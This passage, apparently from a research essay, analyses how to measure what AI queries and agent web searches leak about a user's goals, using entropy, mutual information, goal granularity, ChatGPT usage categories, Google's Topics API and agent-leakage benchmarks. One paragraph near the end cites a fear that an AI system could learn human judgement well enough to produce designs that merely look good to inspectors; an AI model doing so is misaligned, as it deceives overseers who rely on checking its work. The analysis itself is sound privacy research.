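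Research on AI users is closer to the case of the solver. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and distinguished three reasons why a request leaves something out. A laboratory may not mention the colour of the membrane because any colour will do. It may know that the membrane must survive steam sterilisation but forget to say so. And it may not say whether the results will be public because it hasn't decided, although it would accept some arrangements and reject others once it saw them. The purpose itself is unfinished only in the last case. The review found that many systems cater for the first and last kinds of request, but it studied what designers assume about users, not what users had in mind, and it covered only open-ended work such as writing and design. *DuetUI* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a small study,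 in which all 12 participants stated their goals in stages, starting from a basic motivation, and the interaction reshaped what they wanted. The second premise is therefore probably true of some purposes, but less often of a laboratory that has already signed a contract.

The conclusion, even where it is true, covers only the undecided part. The philosopher Michael Bratman, on whom Ram and colleagues draw, pointed out that people can commit to an end without settling every detail of how to reach it. For example, a laboratory may have chosen health over industry and left the rest open. An analyst can then limit the secret to the sector, which has 1 bit of entropy. Interface B carries only the choices about results and scale, so it leaks 2 bits when the secret can be any of the eight purposes, but nothing when the secret is only the sector. The smaller calculation is valid, but it leaves out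 anything the laboratory decides later.

### Dispositions and later conduct

A defender of the larger calculation can reply that an undecided person still has a disposition, a settled tendency to want certain things once they come up. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which. After finding one draft too emotional and the next too distant, the user realises the essay should be restrained but personally revealing. To train AI models for such conversations, Kim and colleagues built simulated users whose wishes form a tree from broad to specific. The whole tree exists from the start, but the simulated user can express only the parts the conversation has uncovered. If real people are like this, the tree can be X.

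Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give some support to this reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, by judging the options in several ways and then, where possible, weighing those judgements against one another. The values could exist before the preference does. But Tan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale, so a person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If that person has to choose anyway, the choice may not reflect any earlier inclination.

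Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated users can only discover what they were already disposed towards. Real users may construct a purpose from whatever the AI offers, and Ram and colleagues observe that a different set of options would then have produced a different intent. A full disposition therefore has to specify what the laboratory would want after seeing each possible set. Suppose the solver may show any one of three shortlists of materials, and the laboratory would settle on one of eight purposes after reading it. There are 8³ = 512 possible dispositions, or 9 bits if all are equally likely. An observer who sees one shortlist and learns the resulting purpose has learned 3 bits. The other 6 bits describe what the laboratory would have wanted after seeing each of the other two shortlists.

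Treating the goal as a disposition keeps the calculation valid, but the calculation then concerns what people would come to want under various conditions, which they may not know themselves. This approach also works badly over long periods. Tan, Carroll and colleagues distinguish learning what one wanted all along from genuine changes of value, such as those caused by drift or an act of will. After a genuine change, the new preference need not be a better-informed version of the old one.

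The other reply is to make later conduct the secret, which gives X a true value in the end. But all of the measured leakage can then come from the solver's own influence. Suppose the solver tosses a coin to decide whether to suggest a medical or an industrial use, and the laboratory always follows the suggestion. Anyone who sees the suggestion learns 1 bit about the laboratory's later conduct. An observer who already knew that the laboratory follows all suggestions learns nothing about its disposition. Ram and colleagues warn that users can come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea, so asking the laboratory afterwards may not reveal where the goal came from.

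### One query and four purposes

A laboratory with a definite goal may still have several nested goals. It may want to find a polymer to build a filter, build the filter to supply a town, and supply the town to win a contract. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, connect such goals by asking "why?" to move up the chain and "how?" to move down. The goal at each level is a different secret, and one query can leak very different amounts of information about each.

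Suppose each level has two equally likely alternatives, listed in the table, and the choice at each level depends only on the choice at the level above. With probability 80%, the laboratory chooses the alternative in the same position, first or second, as its choice at the level above. For example, a laboratory that wants a contract supplies a town with probability 80% and a factory with probability 20%. The laboratory names only the polymer it needs in its query to the solver.

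| Level | Alternatives | Chance of guessing correctly after the query | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer | traps lead / blocks salt | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Filter | for drinking water / for process water | 80% | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Customer | a town / a factory | 68% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Final aim | win a contract / publish a result | 61% | 0.03 | 0.28 |

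The query reveals the polymer completely and hardly anything about the final aim. This fall in mutual information follows from the *data-processing inequality*. If the final aim affects the query only through the choice of polymer, the query cannot contain more information about the aim than about the polymer. But a query can also reveal a broader goal without revealing a narrower one. For example, "Which materials does the town's tender allow?" reveals the customer but not the polymer.

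An analyst can keep the calculation valid by choosing one level and naming it, but the result then leaves out the other levels. For the solver's developers, the lowest level is probably the wrong choice, because the solver can't suggest a polymer without information about what the polymer has to do. The analyst can instead treat the whole chain as one secret, which has about 3.17 bits of entropy in this example. The query leaks 1 of those bits. (Adding up the mutual information in the table would give 1.41 bits, which counts the same information more than once.) The 1-bit figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the observer knows the polymer for certain and that everything still hidden is about the levels above it.

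One activity can also serve several broader goals, as Molinaro and colleagues note, so the laboratory may want its filter both for the contract and for a publication. The formulas allow only one true value, but the analyst can include "both" as a value alongside "contract only" and "publication only". This works for any finite list of goals, though the resulting figure doesn't show which goal matters more to the laboratory.

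### Goals that change

A user's goal can seem to change when the user is only adding details. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) distinguish between revealing a detail of a fixed intent ("I am vegan"), revising a detail (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York as a whole), and switching to another task (booking a table). The first kind of step tells an observer more about the same X, while the other two give X a new value and make some of the observer's knowledge out of date. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests that assuming one definite goal often works within a session but fails over months, as people's higher-level goals shift.

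*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, 2014) extends the theory of leakage to secrets that change. The secret has a value at each time step, and a rule, which may be random, produces the next value from what has happened so far. An analyst can then measure leakage about the current value, the whole sequence of values or the rule.

Suppose a laboratory works for either health or industry each month, and an observer can tell which from its queries. The laboratory either stays in the same sector all year or alternates, and both rules and both starting sectors are equally likely. The observer learns the starting sector from January's queries and the rule from February's, and can then predict the goals for the rest of the year. The year's sequence of goals has only 2 bits of entropy, and the observer has both after two months. If the laboratory instead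 chose its sector by tossing a fair coin each month, the sequence would have 12 bits, and the observer would have 2 of them after two months.

It is natural to expect a frequently changing secret to be safer, and in one of their experiments Mardziel and colleagues found something like this. Simulated police look for a drug dealer's stash in eight places. While it stays put, every search improves their chances, but each random move sets them back. (Police who can choose when to raid don't suffer in the same way: extra time can only improve their expected success.)

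In another experiment, however, more frequent moves helped the police. There are five buildings with 24 floors each, and each of 24 gangs keeps to one floor, whichever building it uses. A gang moves its stash between buildings in its own fixed pattern. The police can sometimes see which building the stash is in, but never which floor, and a successful raid needs both. If the stash never moved, they would have only a 1 in 24 chance of choosing the right floor, however long they watched. Each move reveals part of the pattern, and the pattern identifies the gang and therefore the floor. If the police could always see the building, they would need about 4 observations if the stash moved at every step, but about 20 if it moved at every fifth step.

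The general reason is that each new value is another sample of the rule that produces the secrets, and if that rule involves little randomness, the sample helps an observer work out past, present and future values (Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks, 2017, *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions*). Mardziel and colleagues conjecture that the effect requires a strong correlation between the secret and its rule. A laboratory whose projects follow a parent company's programme might meet that condition, but one that accepts any work it is offered probably would not.

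All three choices of secret give valid figures. A figure for the current goal leaves out what the observer learned about abandoned projects, which a competitor might still find useful. A figure for the sequence includes that information, but the total entropy usually grows with the length of the period, so an analyst shouldn't compare a figure for a month with one for a year. A figure for the rule measures the laboratory's habits and may indicate little about its current goal.

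The rule can also depend on the system's past outputs. This lets the model, which Mardziel and colleagues apply to passwords and locations, describe a laboratory that forms its next goal after reading the solver's answer, if the analyst adds a value for "no goal yet". The rule then serves as the disposition in the earlier reply to the no-fact objection.

### Several people, one account

When colleagues share an account, "the user's goal" could refer to several variables. Suppose three chemists use one account equally often, and each works in health or industry with equal probability, independently of the others. One anonymous query reveals its author's sector.

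| What X refers to | Entropy of X (bits) | Mutual information from one query (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of whoever typed the query | 1 | 1 |
| The list of all three chemists' goals | 3 | 0.31 |
| The goal that most of them have | 1 | 0.19 |
| A goal that the management chose separately | 1 | 0 |

The typist's goal is the easiest to define, but the typist changes from one query to the next, so a leakage figure for that goal doesn't measure what the observer learns about any one chemist. The list records each chemist's goal separately and includes goals that the typist doesn't have. The majority's goal gives the group a single purpose but hides disagreement, and with an even number of chemists the analyst needs a rule for ties. Outsiders may care most about the management's goal. It has no effect on the queries here, but if it influenced what the chemists worked on, the observer would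 learn something about it from the queries.

A group may also have no common purpose. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people at the same meeting had different ideas of what it was for. If the chemists and their managers have never agreed on what the membrane is for, "the laboratory's goal" has no true value, even if every chemist has a definite goal.

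## Deciding when two goals count as the same

Even if everyone in a laboratory agrees on one goal, the analyst has to decide which other goals count as the same one. Suppose one laboratory wants a dialysis membrane for under €5 a unit and another wants one for under €6. If the analyst treats these as the same goal, they share one value of X, and no observation can leak the difference between them. Otherwise, a question about prices may leak information.

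The analyst's rule has to be an *equivalence relation*. This means that every goal counts as the same as itself; if goal A counts as the same as goal B, then B counts as the same as A; and if A counts as the same as B, and B as the same as C, then A counts as the same as C. Such a rule sorts the goals into groups that don't overlap, and each group becomes one value of X. The granularity of the goal space is how finely the rule sorts the goals. One rule is finer than another if it splits at least one of the other rule's groups and never puts goals from different groups together.

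The last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the analyst counts two target prices as the same when they are within €1 of each other. Then €5 is the same as €6, €6 is the same as €7, and after 45 such steps €5 is the same as €50. To avoid this, the analyst can use price bands, such as "under €10", and accept that €9.90 and €10.10 fall into different bands although €1 and €9.90 share one. The same difficulty arises when sorting goals into groups by any score of how alike they are, because likeness varies by degree but a goal is either in a group or outside it.

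### Wording, meaning and action

Dialysis removes urea, a waste product, from a patient's blood but has to leave behind albumin, a protein. Suppose the solver receives two requests:

- "Which cheap polymer would suit a dialysis membrane?"
- "Which cheap polymer lets urea through and holds back albumin?"

The two requests differ in wording. They also differ in meaning, if requests mean the same thing only when anything that satisfies one must satisfy the other. A polymer that separated the two molecules perfectly but made blood clot would satisfy the second request but not the first. But if the solver answers "polysulfone" to both, the requests are the same in the action they lead to.

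A request only states a goal, but it may be the best statement of the goal that an analyst has. Suppose the laboratory is equally likely to send any of eight differently worded requests. Four ask for a dialysis polymer, two for a polymer that separates urea from albumin, and two for one that removes salt from seawater. The solver answers "polysulfone" to the first six and "polyamide" to the last two. It reads the request, so it learns for certain which group the request belongs to.

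| Requests count as the same if they have | Sizes of the groups | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same wording | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| the same meaning | 4, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| the same answer from the solver | 6, 2 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The 0.81 bits in the last row are necessary for a correct answer, because the solver can't choose correctly between polysulfone and polyamide without information about which one the laboratory needs. The developers could only reduce this leakage by making the solver less useful. The other 0.69 bits in the figure for meaning concern whether the laboratory mentioned dialysis, which the solver doesn't need to give these answers. The main benefit of grouping goals by action may be that it separates the leakage a service requires from the leakage it merely permits.

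The drawback of grouping by action is that the groups depend on the solver. If the developers add data on blood clotting, the solver may start to answer the two kinds of medical request differently, and the figure will rise even though the laboratory's requests haven't changed. A solver that is sensitive to phrasing might also give different answers to two paraphrases of the same request. Grouping by action would then separate requests that grouping by meaning puts together, and neither rule would be finer than the other.

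Grouping by meaning doesn't depend on the solver, but someone has to judge what sentences mean. Research on *semantic entropy*, a measure of how unsure a language model is of its answer, offers a way to automate this. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model tests whether the answers in each pair entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Answers that do are grouped together, and the entropy of the groups shows how much the answers vary in meaning, not just in wording. An analyst could group sentences that state goals in the same way.

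Mutual entailment is a strict test for goals. A laboratory that wants "a cheap dialysis membrane for rural clinics" wants a cheap dialysis membrane, but the reverse doesn't follow, so the two goals go into separate groups. Every extra detail creates another group, and people who describe their goals at length will seem to have more to leak. Accepting entailment in one direction would put the two goals together, but that rule isn't symmetric, so it would not define groups. A model's judgements of entailment can also break the chain condition by matching A with B and B with C but not A with C. The groups may then depend on the order in which the analyst compares the sentences.

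### The scale set by a list of categories

Many analysts will avoid these judgements by adopting someone else's list of categories. The length of that list then largely determines how many bits can leak, as the published figures on ChatGPT show.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of the chatbot. One of their classifications has three categories. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request an output such as a text or some code, and "expressing" messages do neither. FlowingData's *What people use ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the shares as 49%, 40% and 11%, so the entropy is

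−(0.49 log₂ 0.49 + 0.40 log₂ 0.40 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11) ≈ 1.38 bits

The researchers also sorted the messages into 24 topics, which they combined into a few broad ones. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the paper, gives many of the shares in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane…* (2025). Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. OpenAI (2026) lists the other four broad topics, which share the remaining 22.3%, as technical help, multimedia, self-expression and "other". Deming doesn't give all four shares for the same period, but the entropy is lowest if one of these topics has the whole 22.3% and highest if each has a quarter of it.

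The same method works for the 24 narrow topics. Deming reports, for example, that tutoring makes up 10.2% of messages, editing or criticising the user's text 10.6%, translation 4.5% and computer programming 4.2%. One limit comes from packing the other messages into as few topics as these figures allow, and the other from spreading them as evenly as possible.

| Classification | Categories | Entropy if all were equally common (bits) | Entropy from the published shares (bits) |
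|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, doing, expressing | 3 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| Broad topics | 7 | 2.81 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Narrow topics | 24 | 4.58 | 3.2 to 4.3 |

An observer who could tell the category of every message in the same set would learn about 1.4 bits per message under one classification and at least 3.2 under another. The researchers also matched messages to 332 work activities from a US government database of occupations, and under that classification the observer could learn up to 8.4 bits per message.

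A message's topic does not determine its place in the three-way classification. According to Deming, about 90% of messages seeking information are asking, as are about 70% of those seeking practical guidance, while technical help is evenly split between asking and doing. So an observer who knows that a message is about technical help still has about 1 bit to learn about whether the user wants an explanation or code. An analyst who cares about both the topic and the kind of help has to combine the classifications, which gives up to 72 categories.

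A list of categories also doesn't settle whether to classify single messages or whole conversations. Deming calls the classification of messages "an art rather than a science", partly because a classifier rarely sees a message's full context. Whole conversations provide more context, but many people keep one endless conversation that jumps between topics. The researchers compromised by classifying single messages while letting the model read up to ten earlier ones. The amount of context matters for leakage because a message such as "make it shorter" reveals very little alone but may be easy to classify after a draft of a grant application. Two observers using the same 24 topics could therefore reach different results if one sees isolated messages and the other sees the whole exchange.

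The shares also change, so the entropies in the table describe only the period that the 2025 paper covers. Deming reports that asking had reached 52% by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia, the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) still sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, so anyone can recalculate the entropies with later shares.

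The classification's aim is a bigger problem for an analyst of secrets. Deming explains that it is meant to distinguish people who want an output to use in production from people who want advice. That distinction is sensible for labour economists, but the membrane laboratory's questions would probably all count as asking, whichever of its eight purposes it had. An analyst using the three-way classification would then find that the questions leaked nothing about the laboratory's purpose, although a competitor who read them might learn whether it was planning a medical product.

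### Interests as a fixed list

Google built the Topics API into a web browser to let advertisers choose adverts by people's interests without using cookies that follow people from site to site. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) describes how it worked. The browser assigned the websites a person visited to topics on a fixed list and found the person's top five topics for each period. An advertiser could then ask for up to three topics, one from each of the last three periods. In 5% of cases the browser gave a random topic from the list instead, so that nobody could be sure a topic was real.

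Google's Topics API has almost everything that a leakage calculation needs. The version that Beugin and McDaniel tested had 469 topics, so one topic could carry at most log₂ 469 ≈ 8.9 bits. The rule for assigning websites to topics and the rate of random answers were both public. Two people with the same topic counted as having the same interest, even if they had read different things.

Google left sensitive subjects such as religion and politics off the list. It later removed 160 topics and added 280, which made the list about a third longer. Advertisers had complained that broad topics such as "News", which many people share, were of little use to them, so Google made the browser rank more specific topics ahead of broad ones, even if the person visited sites about the broad ones more often. Beugin and McDaniel point out that the specific topics may reveal more about a person. They also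 doubt that leaving out sensitive subjects is enough, since a topic on the list may be correlated with a sensitive one that was left out.

The list had a less obvious weakness because several coarse labels can combine into a fine one. Beugin and McDaniel simulated the system on the browsing histories of 1,207 volunteers in Germany. In every week, at least 93% of them had a set of five top topics that was unique within the group. This is unsurprising, since there are about 185 billion ways to choose five topics from 469, or about 37 bits, and singling out one person among 1,207 takes only about 10 bits. The sets were also fairly stable, with at least 47% of people keeping three or more of their five topics from one week to the next.

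Advertisers saw only one new topic per period, and some topics were random, so recognising people was much harder than these figures suggest. The probability of re-identifying a person on another website was 2% after one observation, 3% after two and 4% after three. An analyst who judged the list by the 8.9 bits of a single topic would have missed why the probability rose. Similarly, when a laboratory sends hundreds of queries, each may reveal only a broad category, even though the sequence of categories matches only that laboratory's project.

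Google released Topics in Chrome, but Apple, Mozilla and Brave declined to adopt it. In October 2025 Google announced the end of most of the Privacy Sandbox, the programme that included Topics. Beugin and McDaniel record this in *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox*, a report they have kept up to date since 2024.

### Scoring guesses about prompts

Recent experiments on AI agents mostly have a judge compare an observer's free-form guess with the true goal, instead of using a list of goals. Whoever writes the judge's instructions still has to decide when two goals count as the same.

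*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that run on a user's own computer and consult dozens of websites to answer one prompt. An internet provider can't read the encrypted pages, but it can usually see which sites the computer contacts and in what order. The researchers gave a language model these lists of sites, along with five example lists paired with the prompts that produced them, and asked it to reconstruct the prompt behind each new list.

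Jeong and colleagues argue that a reconstruction threatens privacy if it would make the agent do the same things as the original, even if the wording differs. They call this functional equivalence. In their example, one prompt is a request to compare Italian and Spanish visas for digital nomads, and the other is a question about how work visas differ across southern Europe. The two score fairly low on a standard measure of textual similarity, but an agent would visit similar government websites for both. Functional equivalence resembles grouping requests by the solver's action, except that websites can be more or less similar.

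To measure it they devised OBELS, a set of four scores. It breaks each prompt into an intent (such as "compare"), a type of source (such as a visa process) and an entity (such as Italy). A language model then compares the parts and gives each score a value from 0, for unrelated, to 1, for fully equivalent. The researchers also asked a model to judge the overall similarity of the prompts. These are the averages for their main test, which had 20 prompts:

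| What the judge compares | Average score |
|---|---|
| Function: do the prompts set the same task? | 0.77 |
| Source type: do they call for the same kind of website or service? | 0.735 |
| Entity granularity: are differences such as "Italy" against "Rome and Venice" minor? | 0.64 |
| Meaning: do the entities mean the same? | 0.52 |
| Overall similarity, by a model judge | 0.415 |

The same 20 reconstructions look like a serious leak when judged by the top row and a moderate one when judged by the bottom row. The order makes sense because it is easier to tell from a list of websites that someone is comparing visas than to tell which countries they have in mind.

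None of these figures measures information in bits, or even as a proportion. A score of 0.77 for function doesn't mean that the observer recovered 77% of the prompts or 77% of their content. The score also has no natural zero. When Jeong and colleagues let the observer see only 2% of the websites, it still scored 0.345 for function, presumably because many prompts set one of a few common tasks. The difference between 0.345 and 0.77 is a better guide to what the websites revealed than 0.77 alone. To get bits, an analyst would have to list the possible prompts, give each a probability, and decide how high a score must be for two prompts to count as the same.

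The choice of score also affects how well a defence seems to work. When Jeong and colleagues had the agent run five decoy prompts alongside the real one, the score for function fell by about 27%, from 0.77 to 0.565, and the model judge's score by about 58%, from 0.415 to 0.175. Someone choosing between this defence and one that needs more resources could reasonably decide differently depending on which score they read.

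### Three definitions of a leak

Gurung and colleagues use sharper definitions in *MosaicLeaks*, where the observer sees only an agent's web searches. From the company documents behind each task they compiled a list of private questions with short answers, such as the number of job applications that a retailer received in one quarter (500). They then defined three kinds of leak:

- *Intent leakage*: the observer can state a question that the agent is researching.
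- *Answer leakage*: when someone shows the observer the private questions, it can answer at least one correctly.
- *Full-information leakage*: the observer can state at least one private fact without any such help.

The rule for intent is close to an explicit equivalence relation. Under the judge's instructions, two questions are the same if they ask about the same company, the same measure or relation, and the same period or condition, whatever the wording. The observer may list up to two guesses for each question in the chain. On the judge's five-point scale, a 3 means the observer got only fragments, a 4 means it predicted one true question more or less completely, and a 5 means it predicted several. Scores of 4 and 5 count as leaks.

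These are the rates for four of the six agents that Gurung and colleagues tested without any special training, as a percentage of 344 chains of questions:

| Agent | Intent | Answers | Unprompted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% |

Qwen3-4B leaked its intent more than four times as often as it leaked a fact that the observer could state unprompted. The definition also changes how the agents rank. GPT-OSS-20B leaked its intent less often than Qwen3-8B but leaked answers more often, and both differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs. Of the two, GPT-OSS-20B is therefore the better choice for a company that wants to hide what it is investigating, and Qwen3-8B for one that wants to hide its figures.

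The results for intent also depend heavily on the model that does the guessing and judging. Gurung and colleagues mainly used StepFun-3.5-Flash for both. They repeated the evaluation on 100 of the chains with Claude Opus 4.7, using the same searches by Qwen3-4B. Answer leakage barely changed, from 19.0% to 18.0%, but intent leakage rose from 51.3% to 96.3%.

This probably has two causes, and the experiment can't separate them. Opus may have guessed the questions better, and it may have accepted looser matches. The second cause is plausible because two research questions can overlap in many ways, while an answer such as "500" is either right or wrong. Agreement between the two models on 300 other runs fits this explanation. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for answers and 0.39 for intent (using a variant suited to five-point scores).

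The difference is large enough to affect conclusions about safety. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to avoid revealing private information in its searches. The training cut intent leakage from 51.3% to 19.0% by StepFun's evaluation, a reduction of almost two thirds, but from 96.3% to 75.7% by Opus's, a reduction of about a fifth. Under both evaluations, the training helped and greatly reduced the leakage of answers, but the results lead to different conclusions about whether an observer can usually still tell what the agent is researching.

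These rates aren't in bits either, though they are closer to bits than Jeong and colleagues' scores, because each run either leaks or doesn't. Converting them to bits also requires knowing how often the observer would succeed without seeing any searches. Suppose for simplicity that the observer gets a single guess. If it would be right 1% of the time without the searches, a success rate of 51.1% amounts to log₂ 51.1, or about 5.7 bits of min-entropy leakage. If it would be right 10% of the time, because companies tend to research the same few things, the leakage is about 2.4 bits.

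### Choosing a granularity

None of these studies offers a general rule for deciding how finely to divide goals, but their practice suggests three candidates.

An analyst could use **the finest division that the queries can separate**. Two goals then share a group only if they lead to every possible query with the same probability, meaning their rows in the channel are identical. This approach suited reward functions, and here too the mutual information includes everything the queries reveal about the goal. The analyst also doesn't have to decide which differences between goals matter.

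But the groups then depend on the channel, which makes channels hard to compare. Of the laboratory's two interfaces, A reveals the sector and B reveals the plans for results and scale. The finest division has two groups for A and four for B. Each interface leaks 100% of its own secret, but the secrets are different. A fair comparison needs one set of groups for both interfaces, and the analyst still has to choose it. The rule is also hard to apply to real data. No two rows estimated from query logs will be exactly equal, and the more logs the analyst collects, the more small differences will turn out to be real, so the analysis could end up separating laboratories that write "cheap" from those that write "low-cost".

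Another possibility is to **divide goals only as finely as the feared harm requires**, so that two goals count as the same if the observer would cause the same damage by learning either. If the laboratory fears only that a rival in medical devices will learn of its plans, the categories "health" and "industry" may be enough. A large advantage of this approach is that the resulting figure measures something somebody wants to know.

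Grouping goals by harm is difficult because people foresee harms badly. Google left sensitive subjects off its list, which dealt with the harm of revealing someone's religion but not with the risk that harmless interests would together identify the person. There may also be several harms, each requiring its own grouping. A rival wants to know the sector, while a supplier negotiating a price wants to know whether the laboratory is planning mass production. Somebody also has to judge which secrets matter. Gurung and colleagues gave every private fact the same weight because they didn't want to decide what was valuable to a particular company. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means their rates count a leaked date and a leaked merger equally.

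The remaining candidate is **the finest division that human raters can apply consistently**. If two careful raters often put the same goal into different groups, the leakage figure depends on who did the sorting. Labelling errors also distort the figure directly. If one laboratory in ten is labelled with the wrong sector, interface A will seem to leak about 0.53 bits instead of 1, the same drop as when one in ten worded its questions misleadingly. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifications of ChatGPT messages against human judgements for this reason. Gurung and colleagues had people review their questions and answers, but acknowledge that nobody checked whether the judge's verdicts on leakage matched human judgement. Such a check would be worthwhile, given how far apart StepFun and Opus are on intent.

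Consistency alone is a poor guide, however, because it favours coarse groups: raters can easily agree, for example, that a laboratory is asking about membranes. Raters can also agree and be wrong, since they usually see only what the person wrote and may share assumptions about what such people want. Limited data also favours coarse groups. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* warns of a trade-off between precision and granularity in its usage figures, which come from 100,000 messages a month. If those messages were spread evenly over the 332 work activities, each would have about 300, before any division by country or age.

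The analyst should probably define the harm first, because without it there is no reason to prefer one set of groups to another. The analyst can then ask raters to sort a sample into the groups, and merge any groups the raters can't tell apart if the difference doesn't matter to the harm. If it does matter, the analyst should report that nobody can yet measure that secret reliably. Leakage measured with the finest division that the queries can separate is still useful as a second figure, since it shows how much the queries reveal beyond what is relevant to that harm.

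For the solver's developers, this order leads to unexpected groups. Kumar and Garrabrant mainly feared that an AI system would learn enough about human judgement to produce designs that merely look good to its inspectors. That harm may depend a great deal on whether the people checking the design look first at its cost or at its safety tests, and may not depend on whether the laboratory wants its membrane for dialysis or for a refinery. An analyst who took this fear seriously might put all eight of the laboratory's purposes into one group, and instead divide goals by what each would reveal to the solver about how people will check its work.

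## How the figures change when goals are split or merged

Regrouping goals can change the reported leakage even if every laboratory sends the same queries. Giving every goal on the new list an equal probability also changes the prior, which is a separate effect. To isolate the effect of regrouping, we can keep the true probabilities fixed, so that a merged goal gets the total probability of the goals it replaces. Mutual information then follows a simple rule, but min-entropy leakage does not.

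### The chain rule

Let f be the analyst's grouping rule, so that f(X) is the group that contains goal X. For example, X might be one of the membrane laboratory's eight purposes, and f(X) its sector. The uncertainty about the purpose is the uncertainty about the sector plus whatever uncertainty remains once the sector is known:

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X))

The same holds after the observer has seen a query Y:

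H(X | Y) = H(f(X) | Y) + H(X | f(X), Y)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the chain rule for merged goals:

I(X; Y) = I(f(X); Y) + I(X; Y | f(X))

The last term is the *conditional mutual information*, the average amount that someone who already knows the sector learns about the purpose from the query. This term is never negative (Polyanskiy and Wu, *Information Theory*, 2023), so merging goals never raises the mutual information and splitting them never lowers it. The term is zero only if all the goals within each group have identical rows in the channel.

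Suppose an interface shows both the sector and whether the results will be public, and so reveals 2 bits about the purpose. An analyst who merges the purposes by sector will report 1 bit, and the conditional term is the other bit. Anyone with the full channel can calculate this term and publish it next to the main figure to show readers how much the grouping left out.

Merging can also hide all of the leakage. Suppose an interface sends requests to one of two servers, and the observer sees only which server a request goes to. The first server handles public projects at pilot scale and commercial projects at mass scale, and the second handles the other two combinations. The leakage is zero whether the analyst merges the purposes by results or by scale, because half of the projects in each merged group go to each server. But the choice of server leaks 1 bit about the two features together,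 which an analyst who tests one feature at a time would miss. An observer who already knows that the results will be public can infer the scale from the server. Polyanskiy and Wu use the same arrangement, with two coin tosses, to show that conditional mutual information can exceed the unconditional kind.

### Dividing a goal ever more finely

Some goals are quantities, such as the highest price a laboratory will pay for a membrane, and an analyst can divide a quantity into as many bands as they like. It follows from a theorem of Gelfand, Yaglom and Perez that the mutual information approaches a definite value as the divisions become finer:

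I(X; Y) = sup I(f(X); g(Y))

Here f and g range over all ways of sorting the goals and the observations, respectively, into finitely many groups, and "sup" means the smallest number that none of the figures exceeds. Any finite list of goals therefore gives a figure that is at most the true mutual information, and splitting goals either raises the figure toward that value or leaves it unchanged.

Entropy usually has no such limit. If the price is equally likely to lie anywhere in a €16 range, and the analyst divides that range into bands of width Δ, there are 16/Δ equally likely bands. The entropy is then log₂(16/Δ), or 4 + log₂(1/Δ), so halving the width adds 1 bit. Gray (1990), in *Entropy and Information Theory*, notes that entropy is generally infinite for continuous quantities, which is one reason early Soviet researchers in the field worked mainly with mutual information.

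Suppose a laboratory with a maximum price of t euros asks about premium polymers with probability t/16 and about cheap ones otherwise. A laboratory that would pay at most €12 then asks about premium polymers with probability 3/4.

| Width of each band | Number of bands | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Share of the entropy leaked | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
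| €8 | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 19% | 0.58 |
| €4 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 13% | 0.81 |
| €2 | 8 | 3 | 0.27 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 1 cent | 1,600 | 10.6 | 0.28 | 2.6% | 1.00 |

Once there are eight bands, splitting them further hardly changes the mutual information, so the analyst doesn't need to find the right width. But the share of the entropy leaked keeps falling toward zero as the bands narrow. An analyst who reported only that share could make the same question look seven times safer by using one-cent bands.

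Mutual information can stay the same after one split and rise after the next, so a figure that has stopped rising has not necessarily reached its limit. In the example with two servers, splitting one group of purposes by results leaves the figure at zero, and only a further split by scale raises it to 1 bit. Gray also warns that a sequence of divisions that works for one probability distribution need not work for another, although this problem does not arise for ordinary numerical quantities such as prices.

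The mutual information can also be infinite, but only in special cases. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that it cannot exceed the entropy of the observation when the observation is discrete. If a laboratory can send only 1,000 different queries, one query reveals less than 10 bits about its goal, however finely the analyst divides the goals. The mutual information can grow without limit if the goal and the observation are both continuous and the observation determines the goal exactly, for example if the laboratory sets a perfectly precise slider to its maximum price. It then equals the entropy of the goal at every band width, and both go to infinity as the bands narrow.

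A little noise in the observation usually prevents this. If the goal is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_X, and the observer sees it with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ_N, the mutual information is

I(X; Y) = ½ log₂(1 + σ_X² / σ_N²)

This is about 3.3 bits if the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, and about 6.6 bits if it is a hundredth. An infinite figure for real queries would therefore probably mean that the analyst modelled the observation as more precise than it is.

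### Detail that no query depends on

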